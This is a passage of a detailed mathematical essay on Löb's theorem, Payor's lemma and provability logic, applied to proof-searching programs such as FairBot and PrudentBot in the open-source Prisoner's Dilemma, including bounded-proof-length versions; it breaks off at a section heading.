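Suppose that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L such that

PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ).

L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". PA proves each of the following lines.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
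| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Necessitation, from 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Distributivity, from 2 |
| 4 | □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ) | Distributivity |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Internal necessitation |
| 6 | □L → □φ | From 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | Hypothesis |
| 8 | □L → φ | From 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Diagonal lemma, from 8 |
| 10 | □L | Necessitation, from 9 |
| 11 | φ | From 8 and 10 |

The proof doesn't use the hypothesis until line 7, so the first six lines hold for every φ, including false ones. The mathematician Andrew Critch based *Löb's Lemma* on this, which states that PA ⊢ □L ↔ □φ. Lines 1 to 6 prove □L → □φ. For the converse, φ implies □L → φ, and hence L, so necessitation and distributivity give □φ → □L. Critch finds the theorem much easier to grasp when the lemma is presented separately.

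*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that the argument resembles Curry's paradox, which seems to prove any claim, such as that pigs can fly. Take a sentence S that reads "if this sentence is true, pigs can fly". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional it states holds and its condition is met, so pigs can fly. We have now shown that if S is true, pigs can fly. This is what S claims, so S is true, and therefore pigs can fly. PA cannot express "is true" for its own sentences, so L uses "is provable" instead. The paradox then disappears, because a proof of L gives us only a proof of φ (line 6), whereas Curry's argument gives us φ itself. A reader of *Löb's Lemma* observed that Löb's hypothesis restores the missing step, from □φ to φ.

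### From Löb to Gödel and back

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction, ⊥. In classical logic "not A" is equivalent to "A implies ⊥", so the consistency statement ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove □⊥ → ⊥ and so, by Löb's theorem, ⊥.

We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose again that PA ⊢ □φ → φ, and let T be PA with ¬φ as an extra axiom. The box still means provability in PA.

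1. T proves both ¬φ and □φ → φ, so it proves ¬□φ.
2. If T proved a contradiction, PA would prove that ¬φ leads to a contradiction, and so would prove φ. PA can follow this reasoning, which gives PA ⊢ ¬□φ → Con(T).
3. T therefore proves Con(T), its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T is inconsistent.
5. So PA proves φ, by the reasoning in step 2.

This proof doesn't need the sentence L, and it makes the result less mysterious. If PA does not prove φ, then T is consistent, and a PA proof of □φ → φ would let T prove its own consistency. The usual mistake is losing track of which theory each provability claim is about. Gödel's theorem applies to T, while Löb's hypothesis concerns proofs in PA.

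Readers who prefer programs to modal notation can prove the Gödel half, the second incompleteness theorem, with a halting argument. By the recursion theorem, there is a program Z that searches for a T-proof that Z never halts, and halts if it finds one. If Z did halt, T could prove that it halts by tracing the run, but T would also have proved that it never halts. So if T is consistent, Z never halts. Now suppose that T proves its own consistency. T can then repeat this argument and prove that Z never halts. Z finds that proof and halts, which makes T inconsistent. The argument still uses internal necessitation implicitly, since T has to prove that whenever Z halts, T proves that it halts.

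### Two mistakes

If a theory meets the derivability conditions and proves □φ → φ for every φ, where □ means provability in that theory, then it proves everything, so it is a mistake to take □φ → φ for granted. One can, however, add to PA every sentence □φ → φ in which □ means provability in PA. The enlarged theory is sound, because all these sentences are true. It proves that PA is consistent but doesn't prove its own consistency, since provability in the enlarged theory is a different predicate from provability in PA.

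A reader of LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* came close to this mistake by asking whether an agent could reason on the assumption that its own decisions are reliable. LaVictoire replied that if this meant a theory that assumes its own consistency, the theory would be inconsistent. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write such a theory down, but the theory proves its own consistency in one line, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

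The other mistake is to turn Löb's rule into an implication. Yudkowsky set it as a puzzle in the post that introduced his guide, *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* (2008). The deduction theorem of classical logic states that if PA with an extra axiom H proves F, then PA proves H → F. Löb's theorem seems to take us from □C → C to C, so apparently PA proves

(□C → C) → C

for every C. By propositional logic this implies ¬□C → C, so every unprovable sentence is true. Nobody can prove that 2 = 1. Therefore 2 = 1.

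Dozens of comments followed, many of which blamed the deduction theorem in general terms. Yudkowsky insisted that an exact answer had to name a step of the proof. In the table above it is line 10. Necessitation allows us to put a box in front of anything PA proves, but if □C → C is only an assumption, then line 9 is something that PA proves with the help of that assumption. PA may have no proof of L on its own, and □L claims that it has. (In Yudkowsky's numbering, the faulty step is the eighth.)

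Necessitation can fail badly under an assumption. For example, PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom proves Con(PA), but it also proves that PA does not prove Con(PA), because PA can prove Gödel's second theorem about itself. The extended theory therefore proves a sentence and refutes the boxed version. The bad implication, (□C → C) → C, fails in the same case, since with ⊥ for C it is equivalent to the claim that PA is inconsistent.

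The correct implication has a box on both sides:

PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

To prove it, let A be □φ → φ and let S be the whole sentence □A → □φ. Working inside PA, suppose that □S and □A both hold. Internal necessitation gives □□A. From □S and □□A, distributivity gives □□φ. Since □A is □(□φ → φ), distributivity applied to □A and □□φ gives □φ. So PA proves □S → (□A → □φ), which is □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. Writers use the name "Löb's theorem" for both this sentence and the rule.

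### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a relative of Löb's theorem with a much shorter proof:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Payor's Lemma first appeared in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023), which used it to show that programs able to reason about one another can provably cooperate. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) then put each line of the proof into words. In this reading, x means "everyone in the group cooperates", and □x means "the group verifies that everyone will cooperate". The group is trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that if the group verifies that everyone will cooperate, then everyone does.

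| Line | Sentence | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Tautology | A group that cooperates is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and distributivity, from 1 | If its cooperation is verified, so is its trustworthiness. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Hypothesis | Verified trustworthiness is enough for it to cooperate. |
| 4 | □x → x | From 2 and 3 | It is trustworthy. |
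| 5 | □(□x → x) | Necessitation, from 4 | Its trustworthiness is verified. |
| 6 | x | From 3 and 5 | It cooperates. |

The proof of Payor's lemma needs neither internal necessitation nor the auxiliary sentence L. Reading the box as "it is true that" shows what difference L makes. All three derivability conditions still hold. Löb's hypothesis becomes x → x, which is true for every x, so Löb's theorem would prove every sentence if L existed. No such L exists for truth, because it would lead to Curry's paradox. Payor's hypothesis becomes (x → x) → x, which is equivalent to x, so the lemma remains valid but gives nothing new.

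For PA itself, Payor's lemma adds no theorems. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, points out in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) that □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent in provability logic. One direction is line 2 above and the other is the internal form of Löb's theorem. The hypotheses of the lemma and of Löb's theorem are therefore equivalent too. But with the lemma, the proof of group cooperation takes about 6 lines of logic by Critch's count, compared with about 18 if one has to prove Löb's theorem first. To use the lemma this way, x must already have the right form. An author can arrange this when x describes programs yet to be written, but not when x is Goldbach's conjecture.

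### A version for probabilities

People are interested in the lemma mostly because they hope it still holds when agents are merely confident of things, as Löb's theorem does not. Read the box as "has probability above 0.9", and let x be "this lottery ticket will win". I give x a tiny probability, and I am almost certain that I do so. I am then almost certain of □x → x, because an implication is true whenever its first part is false. The internal form of Löb's theorem would therefore require me to give x a probability above 0.9.

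The proof fails at distributivity. If a → b and a each have probability above 0.9, it follows only that b has probability above 0.8, and in general a threshold c drops to 2c − 1. Demski noticed in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) that Payor's proof needs only a weaker rule, which says that if x → y is a theorem, then so is □x → □y. This rule holds for probabilities if the theory proves that a sentence is at least as probable as any sentence that provably implies it. Line 1 of Payor's proof is a tautology, so the weaker rule is enough to reach line 2. Line 4 of Löb's proof distributes the box over □L → φ, which is not a theorem at that point, so the weaker rule does not apply.

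Demski headed the post "too good to be true?" and did not prove that the axioms are consistent with the ordinary laws of probability. They are, though the easiest proof uses only the probabilities 0 and 1, and the axioms were meant for agents with degrees of belief in between. The proof starts by assigning probability 0 to every sentence. Each later stage assigns 1 to the sentences that are true when "probability" refers to the previous assignment, and 0 to the rest. Every theorem of the system is true from some stage onwards, and a contradiction is never true, so the system proves no contradiction.

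In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to prove the lemma in the probabilistic logic from MIRI's November 2012 workshop. The argument assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski objected that this is false in that logic. Take a sentence M equivalent to "M has probability less than 1". If M had probability less than 1, the logic would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to M. So M must have probability 1, which makes it false, and no sound theory can prove it. In October 2024 Kumar added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" and asking readers not to take it literally, while standing by some of the intuitions.

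So Payor's lemma holds for probabilities under plausible and consistent assumptions, but nobody has proved it in an established theory of graded belief about oneself. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, a topic page last edited in May 2026, still describes the generalization as a possibility. The cooperation result covers one strategy for one known game. According to Demski's 2025 comparison, even with the lemma, nobody has a general procedure by which an agent could use it to make decisions.

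### Explanations for people who are not logicians

Yudkowsky's guide assumes only that the reader can follow an "if … then". A smiling face stands for PA, and whatever PA proves goes in its speech balloon, so a proof about proofs becomes a balloon within a balloon. The guide is strongest where it distinguishes Löb's hypothesis ("a proof of C implies C") from the sentence L ("a proof of L implies C"), which beginners easily confuse. It also gives an English version of L that refers to itself by substitution rather than by the word "this". But every line sits in the same kind of balloon, so the drawings don't show that necessitation applies only to theorems, not to assumptions. This is one reason the 2 = 1 puzzle misled so many people. Critch, in *Open technical problem* (2022), called the guide the best attempt so far but "still quite confusing", and attributed the confusion to L.

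LaVictoire's introduction requires some experience with mathematical proofs and programming, but no logic beyond the usual connectives. It explains self-reference with programs that print their own source code, which suits programmers, and it also discusses the theorem's uses in MIRI's research, which the cartoons barely cover. At least one reader found the derivation of Gödel's second theorem too fast and reported staring at it for fifteen minutes. LaVictoire agreed that the text needed another sentence explaining that "not A" is equivalent to "if A, then false". Another reader, who had read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, still wanted to know what a formal system was.

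Critch has written several explanations of the theorem, which suit different purposes. *Open technical problem* has the best one-sentence explanation: if people believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, they will believe the prophecy. This matches the internal form of the theorem, with belief in place of proof. *Löb's Theorem for implicit reasoning in natural language* uses party invitations to make self-reference familiar to readers with no mathematics, since "you are hereby invited" refers to itself without seeming odd. However, these readers may wrongly conclude that the theorem applies to real guests. In *Löbian emotional processing of emergent cooperation*, a companion piece on how people cooperate, Critch warns that the theorem's hypotheses can hold among real humans while its conclusion fails.

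*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* is the easiest to follow from start to finish, but it explains a different result, and it reads smoothly partly because it omits "it's verified that", the words that stand for the turnstile, from every line. Without those words, the step from "the group is trustworthy" to "its trustworthiness is verified" looks like a leap. It is valid only because the previous line was a theorem. *Löb's Lemma* is for people who already know the notation and want a proof they can remember. Several of its readers could not tell ⊢ from □, and Critch expanded the section on notation and added a warning about mixing the deduction theorem with necessitation.

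The Cartoon Guide suits someone who just wants to know what the theorem is and why it is odd, and its puzzle is worth trying before looking at the comments. LaVictoire is better for a programmer who plans to read the MIRI papers next. Critch's version of Payor's lemma is useful for explaining to a general audience how self-fulfilling agreements can work, though the explanation should mention that the lemma isn't Löb's theorem. None of these is enough for anyone who intends to write their own proofs. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* is better for that, because its twelve-line proof names the condition behind each step, and one of the exercises around it asks the reader to show that provability logic becomes inconsistent if one adds □φ → φ for every φ.

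## Working out what programs do when they reason about each other

Löb's theorem settles what happens when two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so under standard game theory each player should defect, even though both would get more if both cooperated.

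Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, since each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" and thought, controversially, that the players need only know that they think alike. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead makes the stronger assumption that the players are programs that can read each other's source code before acting.

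### Cooperating only with an exact copy

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 independently found a program that cooperates in this setting. CliqueBot, as people now call it, cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When two CliqueBots meet, each gets 2 points. A player who submits any other program faces a defecting CliqueBot and gets at most 1. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs like this, where neither player could gain by submitting a different one. (Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so the idea makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.)

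CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text and ignores behaviour. Two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* that Howard's version was in BASIC and McAfee's was a formula of recursion theory, so even the two originals would have defected against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would then have to foresee every suitable partner.

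A program can also run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever gives an answer. Levine describes a fix in which a program occasionally acts immediately without simulating anything, which ends the chain of simulations.

### FairBot

FairBot looks for a proof about its opponent. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y" and FB for FairBot. The rule is then

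FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

The diagonal lemma lets the rule mention FairBot itself.

A program is unexploitable if no opponent defects against it while it cooperates. FairBot has this property because PA is sound. If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so X does cooperate.

It is less obvious what FairBot does against itself. Each copy cooperates only if PA proves that the other does, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent with that. But the rule gives

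PA ⊢ FB(FB) ↔ □FB(FB),

so FB(FB) is equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence, and Löb's theorem shows that PA proves it. FairBot therefore cooperates with itself. Vladimir Slepnev found this result in an unpublished draft.

The two programs need not be copies. Suppose that two programmers write FairBot separately, and let A and B be the sentences that the first version cooperates with the second and that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves □A → B and □B → A from the two rules. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part, so PA also proves

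□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B),

and Löb's theorem gives A ∧ B. The argument works for different programming languages and different Gödel codings.

Two FairBots cooperate even if they use different theories, as long as both theories include PA. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which one FairBot uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. They still cooperate, but the second FairBot can be exploited because its theory is unsound. For example, an opponent that cooperates exactly when PA proves a contradiction always defects, but the unsound theory proves that it cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

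### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues reject the defence that this is decent behaviour, because people don't apply that standard to things that take no account of what they do. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so with suitable payoffs it plays the part of CooperateBot. Even so, nobody would go out and infect friends to return the favour. They grant that the case would be different if the virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly.

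Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with X if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1, which is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, and so on. Since PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence follows from ¬□⊥, we can write PrudentBot's rule with PA's box alone:

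PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

### Provability logic

Finding a separate proof for each pair of programs would be slow. Provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), reduces the task to a short calculation. Its formulas contain letters such as p and q that stand for sentences, the usual connectives, ⊥ and the box. The axioms are the tautologies of propositional logic and all formulas of the forms

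□(p → q) → (□p → □q)
□(□p → p) → □p.

The modal axioms of the provability logic GL are distributivity and the internal form of Löb's theorem. Its rules are necessitation and modus ponens. Dick de Jongh showed that internal necessitation, □p → □□p, follows from these, so it doesn't need its own axiom. People dispute what the box means in modal logics of necessity or knowledge, but provability in a fixed theory has, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a unique and unproblematic meaning.

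We turn a GL formula into a sentence of arithmetic by replacing its letters with any sentences of PA and reading the box as provability in PA. If GL proves a formula, PA proves every arithmetical version of it, because GL's axioms express facts that PA can prove about itself. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse, that GL proves any formula whose arithmetical versions are all theorems of PA. So GL contains all the general laws of provability expressible with boxes and connectives. Unlike PA, GL is decidable, but it has no quantifiers.

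GL is decidable because one can test a formula on finite models. A model consists of worlds, some of which can "see" others, and □A is true at a world if A is true at every world it sees. In general these models branch like trees. A match between two programs produces a formula without letters, however, and for such formulas it is enough to look at chains. Number the worlds in a chain 0, 1, 2 and so on, and call them levels. Each level sees exactly the levels below it, so

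□A is true at level n if and only if A is true at every level below n.

No level is accessible from level 0, so every boxed formula is true there, including □⊥. At level 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at level 0. Similarly, □□⊥ is true at levels 0 and 1 and false from level 2 onward.

On a chain, Löb's axiom is mathematical induction. Suppose □(□p → p) is true at level n. Then at every level below n, p is true if it is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so p is true at level 0, hence at level 1, and so on up to level n − 1. Therefore □p is true at level n.

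The levels also show which theories prove a formula without letters. PA proves it if it is true at every level, and PA+n proves it if it is true from level n onwards. The formula is true of the natural numbers if it is true at all sufficiently high levels, because GL reduces it to a combination of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on. All of these are in fact false, since PA is sound, and each is false from some level onwards. The lowest levels describe what would follow if PA or one of its extensions were inconsistent.

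### Modal fixed points

The sentences about FairBot's actions refer to themselves, so a theorem is needed to guarantee that they have definite values. De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved one. If every p in the formula φ(p) is inside a box, then p ↔ φ(p) has a solution H that does not contain p, and H is unique up to provable equivalence. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, considers this theorem the most striking application of modal logic to the study of provability. Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* adds that H can be found by an explicit procedure.

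Gödel's sentence, for example, satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. At level 0, □p is true, so p is false. At every later level, □p is false because p is false at level 0, so p is true. The formula ¬□⊥, which expresses PA's consistency, is also false at level 0 and true at every later level, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to it. Henkin's sentence, which satisfies p ↔ □p, is true at level 0 and then at each later level in turn, so it is equivalent to "true".

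The condition about boxes is necessary because without it an equation can have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or many, as with p ↔ p, which every sentence solves. When p appears only inside boxes, its value at each level depends only on lower levels, so working upwards from level 0 determines every value uniquely. An earlier method by Wiebe van der Hoek and others looked for fixed points of strategies that respond directly to each other's actions, but Barasz and colleagues object that such strategies often have several fixed points or none.

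### The procedure

1. Write each program's rule as a modal formula, with every mention of an opponent's action inside a box.
2. Write an equation for each program's action in the match. If an equation mentions another match, such as the opponent's match with DefectBot, add the equations for that match too, and continue until none is missing.
3. At level 0, count every boxed formula as true and work out the actions.
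4. At each later level, count a boxed formula as true if its contents were true at every lower level, and work out the actions again.
5. Stop when all the boxed formulas have the same values at two successive levels. The actions at that point are what the programs really do.

The stopping rule is safe because the values of the boxed formulas at one level determine their values at the next, so if they stay the same from one level to the next, they never change again. A boxed formula that becomes false also stays false, so the number of changes is at most the number of boxed formulas. Two of the 2014 paper's authors wrote a Haskell program that automates this kind of evaluation.

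The table shows whether the program named first cooperates (T) or defects (F) at each level.

| Match | Equation | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 onwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against itself | FB(FB) ↔ □FB(FB) | T | T | T | Both cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | FB(DB) ↔ □⊥ | T | F | F | Both defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) | T | T | T | Both cooperate |
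| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | PB(CB) ↔ □□⊥ | T | T | F | PrudentBot defects, CooperateBot cooperates |

The equations for PrudentBot are simplified. Its rule for the match with FairBot is

PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB)).

We know from FairBot's match with DefectBot that FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥. The last box therefore contains ¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥, which is a tautology, so we can drop the box. FairBot's own equation is FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). FB(PB) and PB(FB) are both true at level 0, so both are true at level 1, and so on.

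Against CooperateBot, □X(PB) is true at every level, because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. The other part of the rule becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), since CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot too. This simplifies to □□⊥, because ¬□⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to □⊥. Someone who stopped at level 1 would wrongly conclude that PrudentBot cooperates. It defects from level 2 onward, so proving its defection requires PA+2.

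### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove that it does. FairBot defects because there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. To rule out such a proof, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason PrudentBot needs a stronger theory. An opponent that searches for proofs defects against DefectBot because its search fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails.

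If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, its condition about DefectBot would become □¬□⊥ when it played FairBot. This formula is true at level 0 but false from level 1 on, because ¬□⊥ is false at level 0. The weakened PrudentBot would therefore defect against FairBot, and FairBot would defect in return. The weakened PrudentBot would also defect against itself, because the formula for its cooperation with DefectBot is □⊥, the same as FairBot's.

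Using PA+1 for both conditions doesn't help either. That program cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □□⊥ holds, so proving that it defects requires PA+2, and two copies of it defect against each other. The theory for the DefectBot condition must be stronger than the theory for the other condition. Barasz and colleagues add that a much stronger theory there, such as PA+n for a large n, would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

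The online post *Is there only one FairBot?* led to an example of such an opponent. Its author wondered whether FairBot is the only unexploitable program that cooperates with itself and consults no matches with third programs. A commenter who had worked on the question with Anthropic's Claude found that this is true for rules without nested boxes but false in general. A counterexample, which I will call TwiceBot, has the rule

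TwiceBot(X) ↔ □□X(TwiceBot).

TwiceBot is unexploitable, which follows from using PA's soundness twice, and it cooperates with itself at every level. But its cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □□⊥, so PA+1 cannot prove that TwiceBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot and TwiceBot therefore defect against each other. They would cooperate if PrudentBot used PA+2 for its condition about DefectBot.

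### Two slips in a published example

Arbital's *Modal combat* is a convenient introduction to these matches, but its worked example ends with the wrong sign. The example matches FairBot against a contrary program that cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that its opponent cooperates. At level 0 every boxed formula is true, so FairBot cooperates and the contrary program defects. At level 1 FairBot defects because the contrary program defected at level 0, and the contrary program still defects. From level 2 on, the contrary program cooperates because FairBot defected at level 1, and FairBot still defects.

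So the contrary program really cooperates, and FairBot gets 3 points. The article derives the correct formula for the contrary program's action, which is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, but then calls it arithmetically false. The formula is true, because PA does not prove that PA is inconsistent. The formulas □⊥, □□⊥ and so on are all false in reality, so their negations are true.

The article also puts PrudentBot's whole rule in one box, as □[X(PB) ∧ ¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)]. By the usual convention, "and" groups more tightly than "implies", so the formula requires only that *if* X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA is consistent, X defects against DefectBot. DefectBot meets this condition, so a program built from the formula as printed would cooperate with DefectBot and get 0.

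### What Barasz and colleagues proved

Barasz and colleagues call a program a modal agent if a modal formula gives its action in terms of what its opponent does against it and against some simpler modal agents, where every mention of these actions is inside a box. An agent of rank 0 refers to no third program, an agent of rank 1 may refer to agents of rank 0, and so on. The ranks ensure that the second step of the procedure ends. FairBot has rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot.

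The outcome of a match between modal agents depends only on the two agents' formulas, not on the details of their code. A modal agent also responds the same way to any two opponents that provably behave alike. CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent, since it cooperates with itself but not with a reformatted copy.

PrudentBot provably cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and cannot be exploited. No agent of rank 0 can both reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If FairBot cooperates with an agent X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. An agent of rank 0 has no other information about its opponents, so it must treat the two alike. PrudentBot can distinguish them because it also considers how they treat DefectBot.

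### Obstacles to an optimal program

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but among arbitrary programs, none does best against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program.

Restricting attention to modal agents leaves a similar problem. If two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot is an example. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it rewards CooperateBot and punishes every program with the sense to defect. (Arbital leaves as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. Its match with DefectBot comes out as □⊥, so its match with itself is □□⊥, and it defects.)

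For the same reason, the article's claim that PrudentBot dominates FairBot cannot be right. TwiceBot is a counterexample, since it cooperates with FairBot but not with PrudentBot.

Barasz and colleagues found a different obstacle in JustBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. JustBot takes the same actions as FairBot, so modal agents treat the two alike and none can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code will defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates. An agent that is safe from all modal agents can therefore still be exploited by other programs.

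The last obstacle is that a modal formula can look ahead only so far. WaitFairBot_K has the rule

WaitFairBot_K(X) ↔ ¬□^(K+1)⊥ ∧ □(¬□^K⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K)),

where □^K stands for K boxes in a row. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. The paper only sketches a proof, but the levels show why this happens. WaitFairBot_K defects at every level from 0 to K, so up to that point it looks exactly like DefectBot. If K is large, its opponent has already settled on defection by level K. From level K + 1 WaitFairBot_K would cooperate, but only with an opponent that cooperated at level K, so it never does.

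None of this rules out a useful notion of optimality. The paper suggests that PrudentBot may be good enough in practice, because TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but it does not formalize that argument. A commenter on Arbital's page is more pessimistic and doubts that any deeply useful notion exists. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition to other games by telling each agent which position it is playing and allowing more than two actions. But in games with several good outcomes, the players also have to agree on one, and the 2014 paper notes that its agents do not help with that.

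### Why nobody can run FairBot

A program can work out the result of any match between modal agents, but no program can compute what FairBot does against every opponent. Given any program A, let X be an opponent that cooperates exactly when A halts. If A halts, PA can prove this by tracing the run, so FairBot cooperates with X. If A never halts, PA cannot prove that it does, because PA is sound, so FairBot defects. A program that computed FairBot's action against every opponent would therefore solve the halting problem.

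A program also can't simply search through PA's proofs without a limit, because if the proof it needs doesn't exist, it will search forever and never defect. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore let their agents consult an oracle, an imagined device that determines whether PA proves a given sentence. They treat the oracle as a simplification and expect the same results for programs that search up to a large enough limit. Still, Barasz and colleagues don't claim that this kind of cooperation is practical, only that it is possible, since real agents rarely have a perfectly reliable view of each other's source code.

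A. M. Berns's 2026 library *Formalized agent foundations* formalizes the modal agents of the 2014 paper in the proof assistant Lean 4. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it uses unbounded provability, as the original paper does.

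## Adding limits on proof length

FairBot's search for a proof may never end, so nobody can run it as it stands. FairBot_k fixes this by checking only proofs of at most k symbols, where k is chosen in advance. Only finitely many strings are that short, so the search always ends. FairBot_k cooperates with X if it finds a proof that X cooperates with FairBot_k, and otherwise it defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the same program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

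Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate once k is large enough, but proving this requires a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof length. The result is not obvious. Each copy seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists either guessed that both would defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

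### Provability within k symbols

⊢_k φ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and □_k φ is the arithmetical sentence that expresses this. Critch counts symbols rather than lines because a three-line proof may still be too long for any computer to store. Numbers have to be written in binary, so that k takes only about log k symbols. In PA's own notation, SSS…0, writing k would take more than k symbols, so FairBot_k could never find a proof that mentioned k.

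A program can decide whether □_k φ is true by checking every string of at most k symbols, and PA can carry out the same check. PA therefore proves □_k φ → φ for every sentence φ and every particular k, because it proves φ if φ has a short enough proof and refutes □_k φ if not. For example, PA proves "if 1 + 2 = 5 has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols, then 1 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ for the ordinary box only when it proves φ, so adding subscripts to the theorem is not enough to get a bounded version.

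Duclaux and colleagues distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse:

- ⊬_k φ: no proof of φ has at most k symbols.
- ⊢_k ¬φ: some proof of ¬φ has at most k symbols.
- ⊢ ¬□_k φ: the theory proves, at whatever length, that the search for φ fails.

FairBot_k defects whenever its sentence has no proof within its length limit k, even if the sentence is true. If the search fails, PA can prove that it failed, but this proof may be much longer than k. So PA can prove that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, which it cannot prove for the unlimited FairBot. However, another program with limit k may be unable to find the proof.

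The derivability conditions now have costs attached.

| Condition | Version with lengths |
|---|---|
| Necessitation | If ⊢_k φ, then ⊢ □_k φ. |
| Distributivity | ⊢ □_a(φ → ψ) → (□_b φ → □_(a+b+c) ψ), for a constant c. |
| Internal necessitation | ⊢ □_k φ → □_E(k) □_k φ. |
| Instances | If ⊢ ∀k φ(k), then each φ(k) has a proof of about log k symbols, and PA proves this. |

E(k) is the number of symbols that PA needs to verify a proof of k symbols. Critch expected it to grow in proportion to k in practical systems. A proof that covers all k at once has a fixed length, so applying it to a particular k takes little more than the symbols needed to write k down.

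### How much a stronger theory can shorten proofs

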